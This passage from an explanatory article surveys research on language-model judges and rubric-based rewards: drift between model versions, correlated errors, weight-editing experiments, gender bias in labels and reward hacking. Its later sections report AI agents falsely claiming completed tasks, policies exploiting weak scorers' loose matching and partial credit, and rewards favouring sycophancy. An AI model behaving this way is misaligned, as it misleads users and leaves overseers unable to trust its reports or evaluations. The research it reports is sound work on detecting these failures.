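| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 |

Because the averages are rounded, some shifts differ by a point from the difference between them. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to the study's prediction that severity would drift while agreement stayed the same, which would have made the drift hard to notice. The tests ran on one hosting platform, so changes to its software may account for some of the shifts.

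The invented company's threshold is just as sensitive to changes in the scorer. If a new version rated "asks for private data" at 0.83 instead of 0.9, the example reply's total would fall from 1.7 to 1.49, and the system would stop flagging it.

#### What averaging can fix

Nine of the twelve models reached the study's standard for self-consistency with a single grading, and the others needed two. Averaging more gradings makes a score steadier but doesn't correct a model's severity. Suppose a model is 150 points too harsh and its scores for one essay scatter by about 43 points, the typical scatter in the audit. Its overall error is √(150² + 43²), or about 156 points. Averaging three gradings reduces the scatter to about 25 points but the overall error only to about 152.

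### Whether one concept affects another

The audit also measured the halo effect, in which a rater who scores an essay higher than expected on one competency tends to do the same on the others. A statistical model calculated the expected scores from each essay's quality, each rater's severity and each competency's difficulty. Across competencies, the differences between actual and expected scores had a mean correlation of 0.26, with individual language models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

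Whether that is high depends on how well human raters separate the traits. On the two ASAP sets with separate scores for writing traits, the human raters' correlations were close to zero on one and 0.26 on the other. The models exceeded the pooled human figure of about 0.15 by just over 0.10, the threshold the study had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

But the models' figure came from Portuguese essays and the humans' from English ones, with different rubrics. The study therefore had the models score the same English essays on the same traits. The result reversed when their scores were analysed together with the human ones.

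| English essays | Models, range | Models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans' figures rose although their scores had not changed. A likely reason, which the study doesn't test, is the way the analysis estimates an essay's quality. With only the humans' scores, the analysis counts an impression that both humans share as part of the essay's quality and removes it. In the joint analysis the models outnumber the humans, so the quality estimate mostly follows the models' scores, and the humans' shared impression remains after that estimate is removed. The joint comparison could therefore make humans look worse than they are. The study leaves the question open and notes that the extra check was run only after the first result was known.

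The audit found that scoring each competency in a separate call was a partial remedy, cutting the median correlation for six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

#### Effects of the other criteria on the list

Scoring all the criteria in one call can also change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts on each criterion alone with their verdicts when given the whole list. On medical conversations from HealthBench, with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. When the same request was repeated, the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so the differences weren't random variation. Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

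If the company adds "the user is a child" to a list that the scorer reads as a whole, the consent scores may also change. An auditor who approved the old consent scores would then have to check the new ones.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether scoring criteria separately makes the verdicts more accurate. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had also judged. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

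| Model | Verdicts that changed between separate and whole-rubric scoring | Verdicts that changed on a rerun of the whole rubric | Accuracy gain from whole-rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

The gains for Luna and Gemini came entirely from one set of learners' essays. Without that set, both models did worse with the whole rubric, by less than a point. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either method, but the choice still changes many individual verdicts. Separate calls are safer for an oversight rule because nobody has to recheck the existing scores each time the list changes.

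### When errors add up

A rule that combines several scores can be more accurate than any one of them, provided their errors are independent. Suppose five scores each vote on a verdict, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three are right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If all five scores are always wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the other four scores add nothing. Suppose instead that a misleading tone makes all five wrong in 15% of cases, their other errors are independent, and each score is still right 80% of the time. The majority is then right only about 85% of the time, and adding more scores with the same weakness cannot raise its accuracy above 85%.

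The same thing happens in the company's weighted sum. If the errors in the three scores are independent and about 0.1 each, they typically change the total by about 0.4. But a scorer biased against the reply as a whole might rate private data and misleading content 0.1 too high and consent 0.1 too low. All three errors then make a flag more likely, and together they raise the total by 0.7.

Errors can also run mostly in one direction. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model judged whether software agents had broken written policies. Two people labelled the same cases and disagreed about one. In the 207 cases where they agreed, the model reported violations in 77% and the people in 20%. The model wrongly reported 121 violations and missed four. A company that used those verdicts to estimate how often its agents break the rules would get almost four times the true rate, and averaging over more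 cases would not correct the error.

#### Different models, same mistakes

Using scorers from several companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found that it provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The panel's majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

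*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether a different type of system would make different errors from language models. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The researchers took the 84 errors about which one such model, Jev, was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and checked how the three language models had answered. Of their 252 answers, 96.0% repeated Jev's error, compared with an estimated 50.3% if the models' errors were independent. For a second decision model, 86.5% of the answers repeated its error, compared with an estimated 47.9%.

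Some of these errors may not be real. Most of the texts had several human raters, who disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 criteria in question. The models may also have lacked instructions that the human raters received. But in either case, agreement between models is poor evidence that a score matches what people mean by the concept.

These panels compare different models' answers to the same question, but a readable rule usually combines one model's answers to different questions. The halo measurements are closer to that case, but they show only that scores move together, not which ones are wrong.

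#### A bound on the combined error

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the worse of two replies:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−E² / 2V)

E is the weighted sum of the criteria's edges. A criterion's edge is its average vote, counting a vote for the better reply as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. A criterion that is right 80% of the time has an edge of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. V is the variance of the weighted sum's errors, and it grows when the criteria tend to be wrong together.

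| Votes, each right 80% of the time | E | V | Limit on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.64 | 75% | 20% |
| Five, independent errors | 3 | 3.2 | 25% | 6% |
| Five, identical errors | 3 | 16 | 75% | 20% |

The limit is loose and strictly covers only correlations below 1, so the last row is an extreme case. But that row shows why duplicate criteria don't help. Five identical criteria have five times the edge of one and 25 times the variance, so E²/V is the same.

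The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better reply more often than not. Rubrics written by a language model may not meet this condition. When GPT-4o wrote criteria from the question, without sample replies, its accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons fell from 55.6% to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Shen and colleagues improved the rubrics by splitting broad criteria, removing misleading or redundant ones, and giving less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. On the same comparisons, the improved rubric reached 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with adjusted weights. Adjusted weights scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than equal weights with both models on both benchmarks.

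The adjustment has drawbacks for a rule that people are meant to read. It uses only how the scores vary together, so it can't distinguish whether they do so because they share mistakes or because the concepts are related. The weights also no longer reflect how much the company cares about each concept.

Plain weighted sums also ignore dependencies between criteria, which Chen and colleagues warn gives false credit. For example, a medical answer shouldn't earn points for stating the right dose if it names the wrong drug. A logical rule can require both, but then a mistake in scoring the drug also removes the credit for the dose.

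### Changes in wording

People often reword a rubric after it goes into use. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that rewording a rubric while keeping its criteria could reduce a judge's accuracy in a target domain, even though its benchmark scores stayed the same. The largest drop was 27.9%. A good benchmark result is therefore not enough to show that a revised rubric will work on other kinds of text.

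The essay audit also found that paraphrasing the rubric could change the models' order from most lenient to most severe. The order stayed nearly the same with the Portuguese rubric but changed much more with the English one. An auditor should therefore treat the exact prompt as part of the rule and require new tests even after an edit that seems only to clarify the wording.

### Agreement on attributes but not on the verdict

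*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models to choose the better of two replies and, separately, to compare the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. It used about 50,000 pairs of replies and set aside two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the replies. Among the other 19, models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 considered the same plan more specific.

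Even when models had at least 20 attributes in common and no recorded disagreement about any attribute, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases, apparently because they weighted the attributes differently. This supports using an open rule, because a holistic judge also weights attributes, but its weights are hidden. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%.

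The 85.9% figure makes the models look more alike than they are. It excludes comparisons where a model changed its answer when the two replies swapped places, and those are probably the hardest. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When two models chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time but about factual accuracy only 64.2%, and a clear set of weights can't settle whether a claim is true.

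### Credit for tasks that failed

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, for example by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, the agents failed 1,730 times and falsely reported success in 616 of those failures.

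Advani tested whether five language models could distinguish false successes from real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65. A checklist of five things to verify didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.58 with or without it. Giving the models the full task specification didn't solve the problem either.

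The judges seemed to rely on the agents' tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored task completion about 0.3 higher in conversations with confident wording such as "successfully" than in those where the agent admitted failure. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped. A scorer for "completed the task" that relies on tone partly measures the agent's confidence.

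A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks. Reviewing the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model judge. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which the judges didn't have, and it did much worse when transferred between airline and retail conversations. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so current ones may do better.

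A more specific rubric may help a little. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model revise a general rubric using conversations labeled with their outcomes. A small judge model wrongly passed 9 of 52 failed attempts with the general rubric and 6 with the revised one, a difference of only three conversations. With either rubric, the judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful attempts.

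Where code can check the result directly, it works better than a language model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 120 computer tasks, using the same lists of requirements. The language model agreed with people on 92.2% of requirements, but on the verdict for only 95 whole tasks (79%). Code that read the state of the application agreed with people on 97.3% of requirements and on the verdict for 113 tasks (94%). Code can check whether a file was saved or a refund was issued, but it can't check a concept such as whether a reply is misleading.

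### What to check before trusting a score

An auditor needs a set of texts in which people have labelled each concept separately. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides one for agents' work, with a human label for every criterion. A company would need its own, drawn from the texts its system will judge. It could then run these checks:

- Score the same texts several times with identical settings, and count the changed answers for each concept. Texts near the threshold deserve extra attention.
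- Count false alarms and misses separately. If only 5% of replies are misleading, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 of them, and a measured detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of 13 points. The sample needs extra examples of rare faults.
- Check whether errors coincide. If the scorer is wrong about consent in 10% of replies and about misleading content in another 10%, independent errors would overlap in about 2 replies out of 200. An overlap of 10 would suggest a common cause.
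- Reorder the criteria, remove one, and reword the others without changing their meaning. The remaining scores should stay about the same.
- Compare scores with records wherever records exist, and include texts in which a confident statement is false.
- Keep a fixed set of labelled texts and score it again after every change of model or prompt. In the essay audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, while the smallest needed about 100.

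## Training experiments that edit the weights

An open reward is most useful if people can change it and get the result they want. A company whose chatbot agrees with users too readily could lower the weight on agreement and train again, without collecting new ratings. That might fail if the score doesn't measure the concept it is named after, or if the change affects training in unexpected ways. Early work on such rewards tested whether they were reliable, and more recent experiments have changed the weights and measured the effects.

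### An early version with 14 weights

In place of an ordinary reward model, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality and readability. They added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature, then fitted one weight per feature to people's choices between pairs of replies. The probability that people prefer the first reply is

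P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the two replies on each feature, multiplied by the feature's weight and added up. In one example, a user asked what they could create with the programming language Java. The first reply was a sentence describing Java as a language for creating applications, and the second was just "Robots". The scores below are in standard deviations from the average.

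| Feature | Weight | First reply | Second reply | Added to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.12 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

These five features give a d of about 0.93 and a probability of 72%. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the scores need checking. Another reply attributed the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century and still received an above-average factuality score of 0.28.

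Go and colleagues tested robustness with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, used the first to select replies, and checked whether the second also scored those replies highly. If it doesn't, the first model has probably learned quirks of its own half. The scores from the two 14-weight models, which have little room to memorise quirks, stayed much closer together than those from two ordinary reward models, even when n was 256.

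In a second test, an existing reward model served as the true standard and labelled the training data. The correlations in the next table measure whether the true score kept rising with the fitted reward as n grew. The win rates come from the language model Claude 2, which compared the best of 16 replies with one picked at random.

| Reward model | Correlation, assistant chats | Correlation, forum posts | Win rate, assistant chats | Win rate, forum posts |
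|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, GPT-3.5 as scorer | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 weights, Flan-T5 as scorer | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, built on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows, because they use the same underlying model and the GPT-3.5 version only went up to n = 16. The open reward does much better on the correlations. Its win rate is clearly higher for assistant chats, but the gap for forum posts is within the margin of error.

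Most of the gain over the ordinary reward model seems to come from asking a pretrained model a question instead of training it on 20,000 comparisons. Splitting the judgement into features may matter less. When Flan-T5 rated helpfulness alone, the win rate for assistant chats was already 70.7%, and using all 14 features raised it by only 3.5 points, about one standard error.

The weights also depended on the scorer. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5, and helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037. Most of the features are correlated, so the fit can shift weight between them without changing the predictions much. It is therefore risky to edit such a reward on the assumption that a single weight shows what people value.

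### Which concepts to label, and which to trust

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on ten concepts and, to reduce labelling costs, lets the model select which concept labels to request next. The paper's best method picks the label with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 90% and 10% that reply A is more truthful than reply B. A label would help to decide between the versions, and the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. If both versions give 50%, a label would not help to decide between them, and the expected gain is zero.

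This method improved concept accuracy faster than requesting labels at random, while accuracy in predicting the preferred reply stayed about the same. GPT-4o provided the labels, so the number of labels saved may differ with human labellers.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets weights without fitting them to preferences. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of replies on ten safety rules. Rules with more widely spread ratings were less accurate at predicting which reply people preferred, and the correlation between spread and accuracy reached −0.96 on one dataset. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how spread out they are. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. This weighting scored 88.5% on a set of safety comparisons, against 85.5% for equal weights.

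The entropy here measures how ratings spread across different replies, so it doesn't show whether the scorer would rate the same reply differently a second time. A rule that gave every reply the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, though it would distinguish nothing, while a rule that sorted replies perfectly into ten equal groups would have the highest possible entropy and get the smallest weight. The correlation held for these ten rules, but a company should check it on its own criteria before relying on it.

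### From a constitution to 89 weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether editing the weights changes a trained model as intended. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale, a source passage and notes for the scorer. About 60% of the criteria concern being helpful or avoiding harm.

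The team revised the criteria so that a change in any weight would have a clear meaning. For example, they split the political balance criterion into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because a single scale can't distinguish a reply that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They also scored feedback that was too harsh separately from feedback that was too soft, so that a higher score always means more of one thing.

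Many criteria rarely varied in the experiments, so the team kept only 89. These were the criteria whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 10% of the time, plus any the team planned to adjust.

They then built a reward for each of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

1. For each prompt, they prepared a small pool of replies that differed in the relevant behaviour.
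2. The model being trained scored every reply on the 89 criteria.
3. The same model read the whole constitution and ranked the replies in each pool.
4. The team fitted 89 weights so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced about 800 of these rankings as well as possible.

The fit assumes that a reply's chance of being picked first is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Three replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would be picked first about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

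To train a model, the team changed some weights, picked the highest-scoring reply from the pool for each prompt in a separate set, and fine-tuned the model to imitate those replies. Only the choice of replies differed between settings. The trained models then wrote their own replies to new prompts.

There was no independent measure of how accurate the fitted rewards were. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with existing black-box reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other tasks. Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since black-box reward models have their own biases.

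### Steering politics and helpfulness

The political test used 2,000 questions on 25 groups of issues. A single setting, β_lean, changed two weights at once:

new reward = old reward + (β_lean / 2) × σ × (right-leaning score − left-leaning score)

Here σ is the typical spread of the old rewards, which makes the settings comparable between models. If σ is 2 and β_lean is 1, a reply that scores 3 for right-leaning arguments and 1 for left-leaning ones gains 2 points.

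Raising β_lean made all three models' replies more conservative, including on seven groups of issues that Gaebler and colleagues had left out of training, such as abortion, guns and climate. Changing β_lean shifted the replies across a range about as wide as that of a collection of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that collection's range.

In the helpfulness experiment, the team used requests for which people had judged the more helpful of two replies to be less safe. For these requests, doing what the user asked was often harmful in itself. The team raised the weights of four criteria together, including "treating the user as an intelligent adult", and didn't change any of the weights on harm. The models became more helpful but also more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request absent from the training data. The edit lets a developer choose a balance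 between helpfulness and safety, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between them.

Gaebler and colleagues also varied the political and helpfulness weights together. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights mostly kept the models in the same political order but made some of them more liberal, especially a version of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative. They expected some interaction because judgements about harm and politics overlap.

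General ability stayed broadly stable, though some trained models followed instructions less well than the originals. Each of these tests had only 200 questions, so they could miss a drop of a few points. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged political lean, helpfulness and harm. The team trained only one model per setting.

### An unintended reward for sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The models rated each piece of writing from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Sycophancy was measured as the average difference between the two ratings, which should be zero for the same text, so no language model was needed to judge the outcome.

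Praise alone doesn't show sycophancy, because a good poem deserves it. The scorer therefore prompted the model for a fresh review of the same text with the user's opinion removed, and compared the two reviews. The original review got a higher score for sycophancy if it was closer to the user's opinion than the fresh one, and a higher score for "performative independence" if it was further away.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma had been given the constitution before ranking the replies and still tended to rank sycophantic ones higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

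A positive weight on one of 89 correlated criteria suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, as the changing readability weight in the earlier system shows. Still, the team's correction worked. It subtracted a penalty for both sycophancy and performative independence, because penalising sycophancy alone could reward models for contradicting the user.

Suppose a user says they love a poem that the model would otherwise rate 3. A review that gives it a 5 has a reward of 1.5 and a sycophancy score of 2, while one that gives it a 3 has a reward of 1.0 and a sycophancy score of 0. With a penalty of 0.5 per point of sycophancy, the first review's reward falls to 0.5, below the second's 1.0.

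The penalty substantially reduced the difference between ratings in all three models. The models had trained on reviews of poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. Strong penalties made it smaller than in any of the existing models used for comparison. Some of the difference remained even when avoiding sycophancy took priority over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring errors, because a sycophantic review still wins if the scorer misses the sycophancy.

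They also fitted a version that ruled out negative weights on desirable criteria and positive weights on undesirable ones, with similar results. A company could use such limits to stop a fitted reward from contradicting its rubric, even on criteria nobody thought to check.

### Gender bias in the training labels

A rubric can also keep out a bias that nobody has found. In another experiment, the models read a description of a person and recommended one of two occupations, one at least 90% female and the other at most 10% female. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

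The team then corrupted the preference labels. Whenever a label favoured the job that went against the gender stereotype, they reversed it with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. At 1, every label favoured the stereotype. They fitted rubric rewards and five black-box reward models to these labels and used each to choose replies for training.

With black-box rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the labels became more biased. The trained models also recommended more films that matched the ratings of the named person's gender, even though the biased labels were only about jobs. With rubric rewards, both shares changed little. Limiting the signs of the weights made no clear difference.

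The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. Its weights were also fitted to about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, while the black-box models were fine-tuned only on the job labels, with twice as many of them. The unaltered rankings may have held the rubric's weights steady, but there is also a more basic reason to expect the result.

### Why a short vocabulary can block a bias

Suppose a model would recommend nursing to a person if it didn't know their name. The biased labels favour nursing for Ashley and electrical work for Michael, although their descriptions are identical. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but none for which group benefits. On that criterion, recommending nursing scores 0 for both people, and recommending electrical work scores high for both. Whatever weight the criterion has, the reward favours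 the same job for Ashley and Michael unless some other score changes with the name. A black-box reward model gets the name as input, so it can learn the stereotype.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the theory behind this. They define a model's bias as the average change in its prediction when the same application presents the person as a man instead of a woman. For a model that predicts biased labels as well as its inputs allow:

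bias = baseline bias + (label gap × gender signal)

The baseline is the bias the model would have with fair labels. The label gap is how much the labels favour men over women. The gender signal is how much the change in presentation raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man, given only the model's inputs. If the inputs carry no gender signal, the label gap doesn't affect the model's bias, however large the gap is. The formula assumes that the unfairness in the labels depends only on gender.

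The team tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added points to men's scores and subtracted the same number from women's. One model received about 1,000 numbers, mostly from a general-purpose system that converts text into numbers. Another received scores on 396 criteria developed with the admissions officers.

The general-purpose numbers had a gender signal of 0.91. Labels were raised by an average of 2.5 points for men and lowered by the same amount for women, a gap of 5 points. The baseline bias was −0.64, so the formula predicts a bias of 5 × 0.91 − 0.64, or about 3.9 points. When the team admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the group selected using the general-purpose model included almost no women. The rubric model had almost no bias at any level, and its admitted group had the highest original scores.

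Removing names and pronouns hid gender less well than the rubric did. A classifier identifying gender from the general-purpose numbers scored 99.6%, where 50% is guessing. It still scored 81.3% after the team removed names and pronouns. From the rubric it scored 61.7%, so the rubric also carried some information about gender.

When the team gave a model both sets of inputs, the bias came back. This model predicted the biased scores better than the rubric model did, but it predicted the original scores worse. This is another reason to be careful with side channels such as the one in Rule Based Rewards.

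#### When a bias gets through

A restricted list of criteria can't block a bias that those criteria can express. In a further test, Isley and colleagues gave an advantage to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included those subjects, so the model could learn to overvalue them. It still admitted more women than the general-purpose model did, but as the advantage grew, the quality of its admitted group fell and eventually became worse than that of the general-purpose model's group.

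Changing an applicant's name and pronouns would not have revealed this, because the subjects the applicant had studied stayed the same and the measured bias stayed near zero. A readable rule helps because an auditor can see a large weight on engineering and ask whether it is justified, but the auditor has to know that the criterion is correlated with gender.

Bias can also enter through the scores. If the scorer rated the same letter of recommendation as stronger when it described a man, even a criterion that looks fair would reflect gender. Isley and colleagues prove that, for a weighted sum, the total bias is the sum of each score's average shift multiplied by its weight. If changing the name raises the leadership score by 0.2 and its weight is 1.5, leadership contributes 0.3. A company could use this check to find which criterion in its own rule to repair.

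Models that used random subsets of the inputs remained almost unbiased, but they admitted weaker groups when they had fewer inputs.

### How much the training tested

In the experiments on Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, the edited reward selected from existing replies. Each pool contained only two job recommendations, four replies to a harmful request, five reviews or nine political answers. A reply that would have fooled the scorer could be selected only if it was already in the pool. Even when a setting gave one criterion absolute priority, training could only imitate the best reply in the pool. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new replies from the model, which gives it far more chances to find the scorer's mistakes.

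An edit can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with a black-box reward, from which they subtracted a penalty for length. At one setting, a reply of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) lost 8 points. Replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The last two changes did not happen without the penalty, so the edit caused them. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores and the length would have called the edit a success.

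Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish an edit that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere or makes the model worse. To tell these apart, the developer has to examine what the newly trained model writes and also measure other behaviours. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out these failures.

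Gaebler and colleagues examined new replies from their trained models, which makes their results more convincing, but they adjusted only eight of the 89 criteria and measured only a few outcomes. They acknowledge that their method can't directly control behaviour missing from the rubric, and that training pressure may shift onto that behaviour, as the theory of omitted attributes predicts. After each edit, a company could score the new model's replies on all the criteria, including those it didn't mean to change, and have people read a sample.

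## Training experiments in which models learn to satisfy the scorer

During reinforcement learning, the reward rises both when replies improve and when the scorer gives credit by mistake, so researchers can't tell from the reward alone whether a policy is exploiting the scorer. To check, they use one scorer to set the reward and other models, usually stronger ones, to grade the same replies without influencing the training.

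### A weak scorer and a strong one

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with five passes through each set. Each question had its own rubric, which the model never saw. All the rubric weights were positive, so the reward formula given at the start reduces to the share of the rubric's total weight that the scorer credited.

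The team trained the model twice in each field, changing only the scorer. To choose the scorers, they compared candidates' judgments with the majority vote of a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Most of its errors in science were undeserved credit, which it gave on 19.8% of criteria, while it wrongly refused credit on 4.4%. The strong scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

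Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training scorer now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, counted by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the new credits weigh 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

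| Field | Training scorer | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the credit the scorer gave for new progress was credit that no panel model would have given. This share rose similarly for versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points.

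Some of the rise may be arithmetic, because as real improvements run out, mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number doesn't grow. But other measures also got worse. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the replies rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak scorer's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong scorer finished at 0.316. By these measures, training with even the weak scorer improved the model overall, and the harm came from training for too long.

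The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the models against labels from medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, the strong scorer 80 and the weak scorer about 75. Since the strong scorer matched the experts as well as the panel did, it may have been right in some cases counted against it. The weak scorer's disadvantage is harder to dispute because it agreed less with the experts.

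### Three kinds of scorer error

Across the four runs, the training scorers wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases the scorer accepted part of a compound criterion. For example, the criterion might ask for a drug and its dose, and the reply names only the drug.
- In 34.6% the scorer credited something the reply never stated, either because it inferred the claim from context or because it overlooked a missing reason or qualification.
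- In 29.4% the match was too loose. The reply mentioned a related idea, or just the right general topic.

The weak scorer made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also hardly changed between fields or during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same kinds of weakness more often instead of finding new ones. Some of that stability could be because the same two models described and sorted every case.

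The largest group of errors, 32.9% of the total, occurred when a criterion joined two requirements and the reply met only one. A company could have the scorer rate each requirement separately and have the aggregation rule give credit only when both are met. Adding the two ratings together would be riskier, because the policy could then earn credit for meeting the easier requirement without meeting the other.

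### Planted biases and replies that praise themselves

A real scorer has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

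One scorer provides the rubric score. A second checks only for a planted feature and sets b to 1 if the reply has it and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the reply itself, and a fixed format. Because CHERRL records the rubric score and b separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to earn its reward from the feature.

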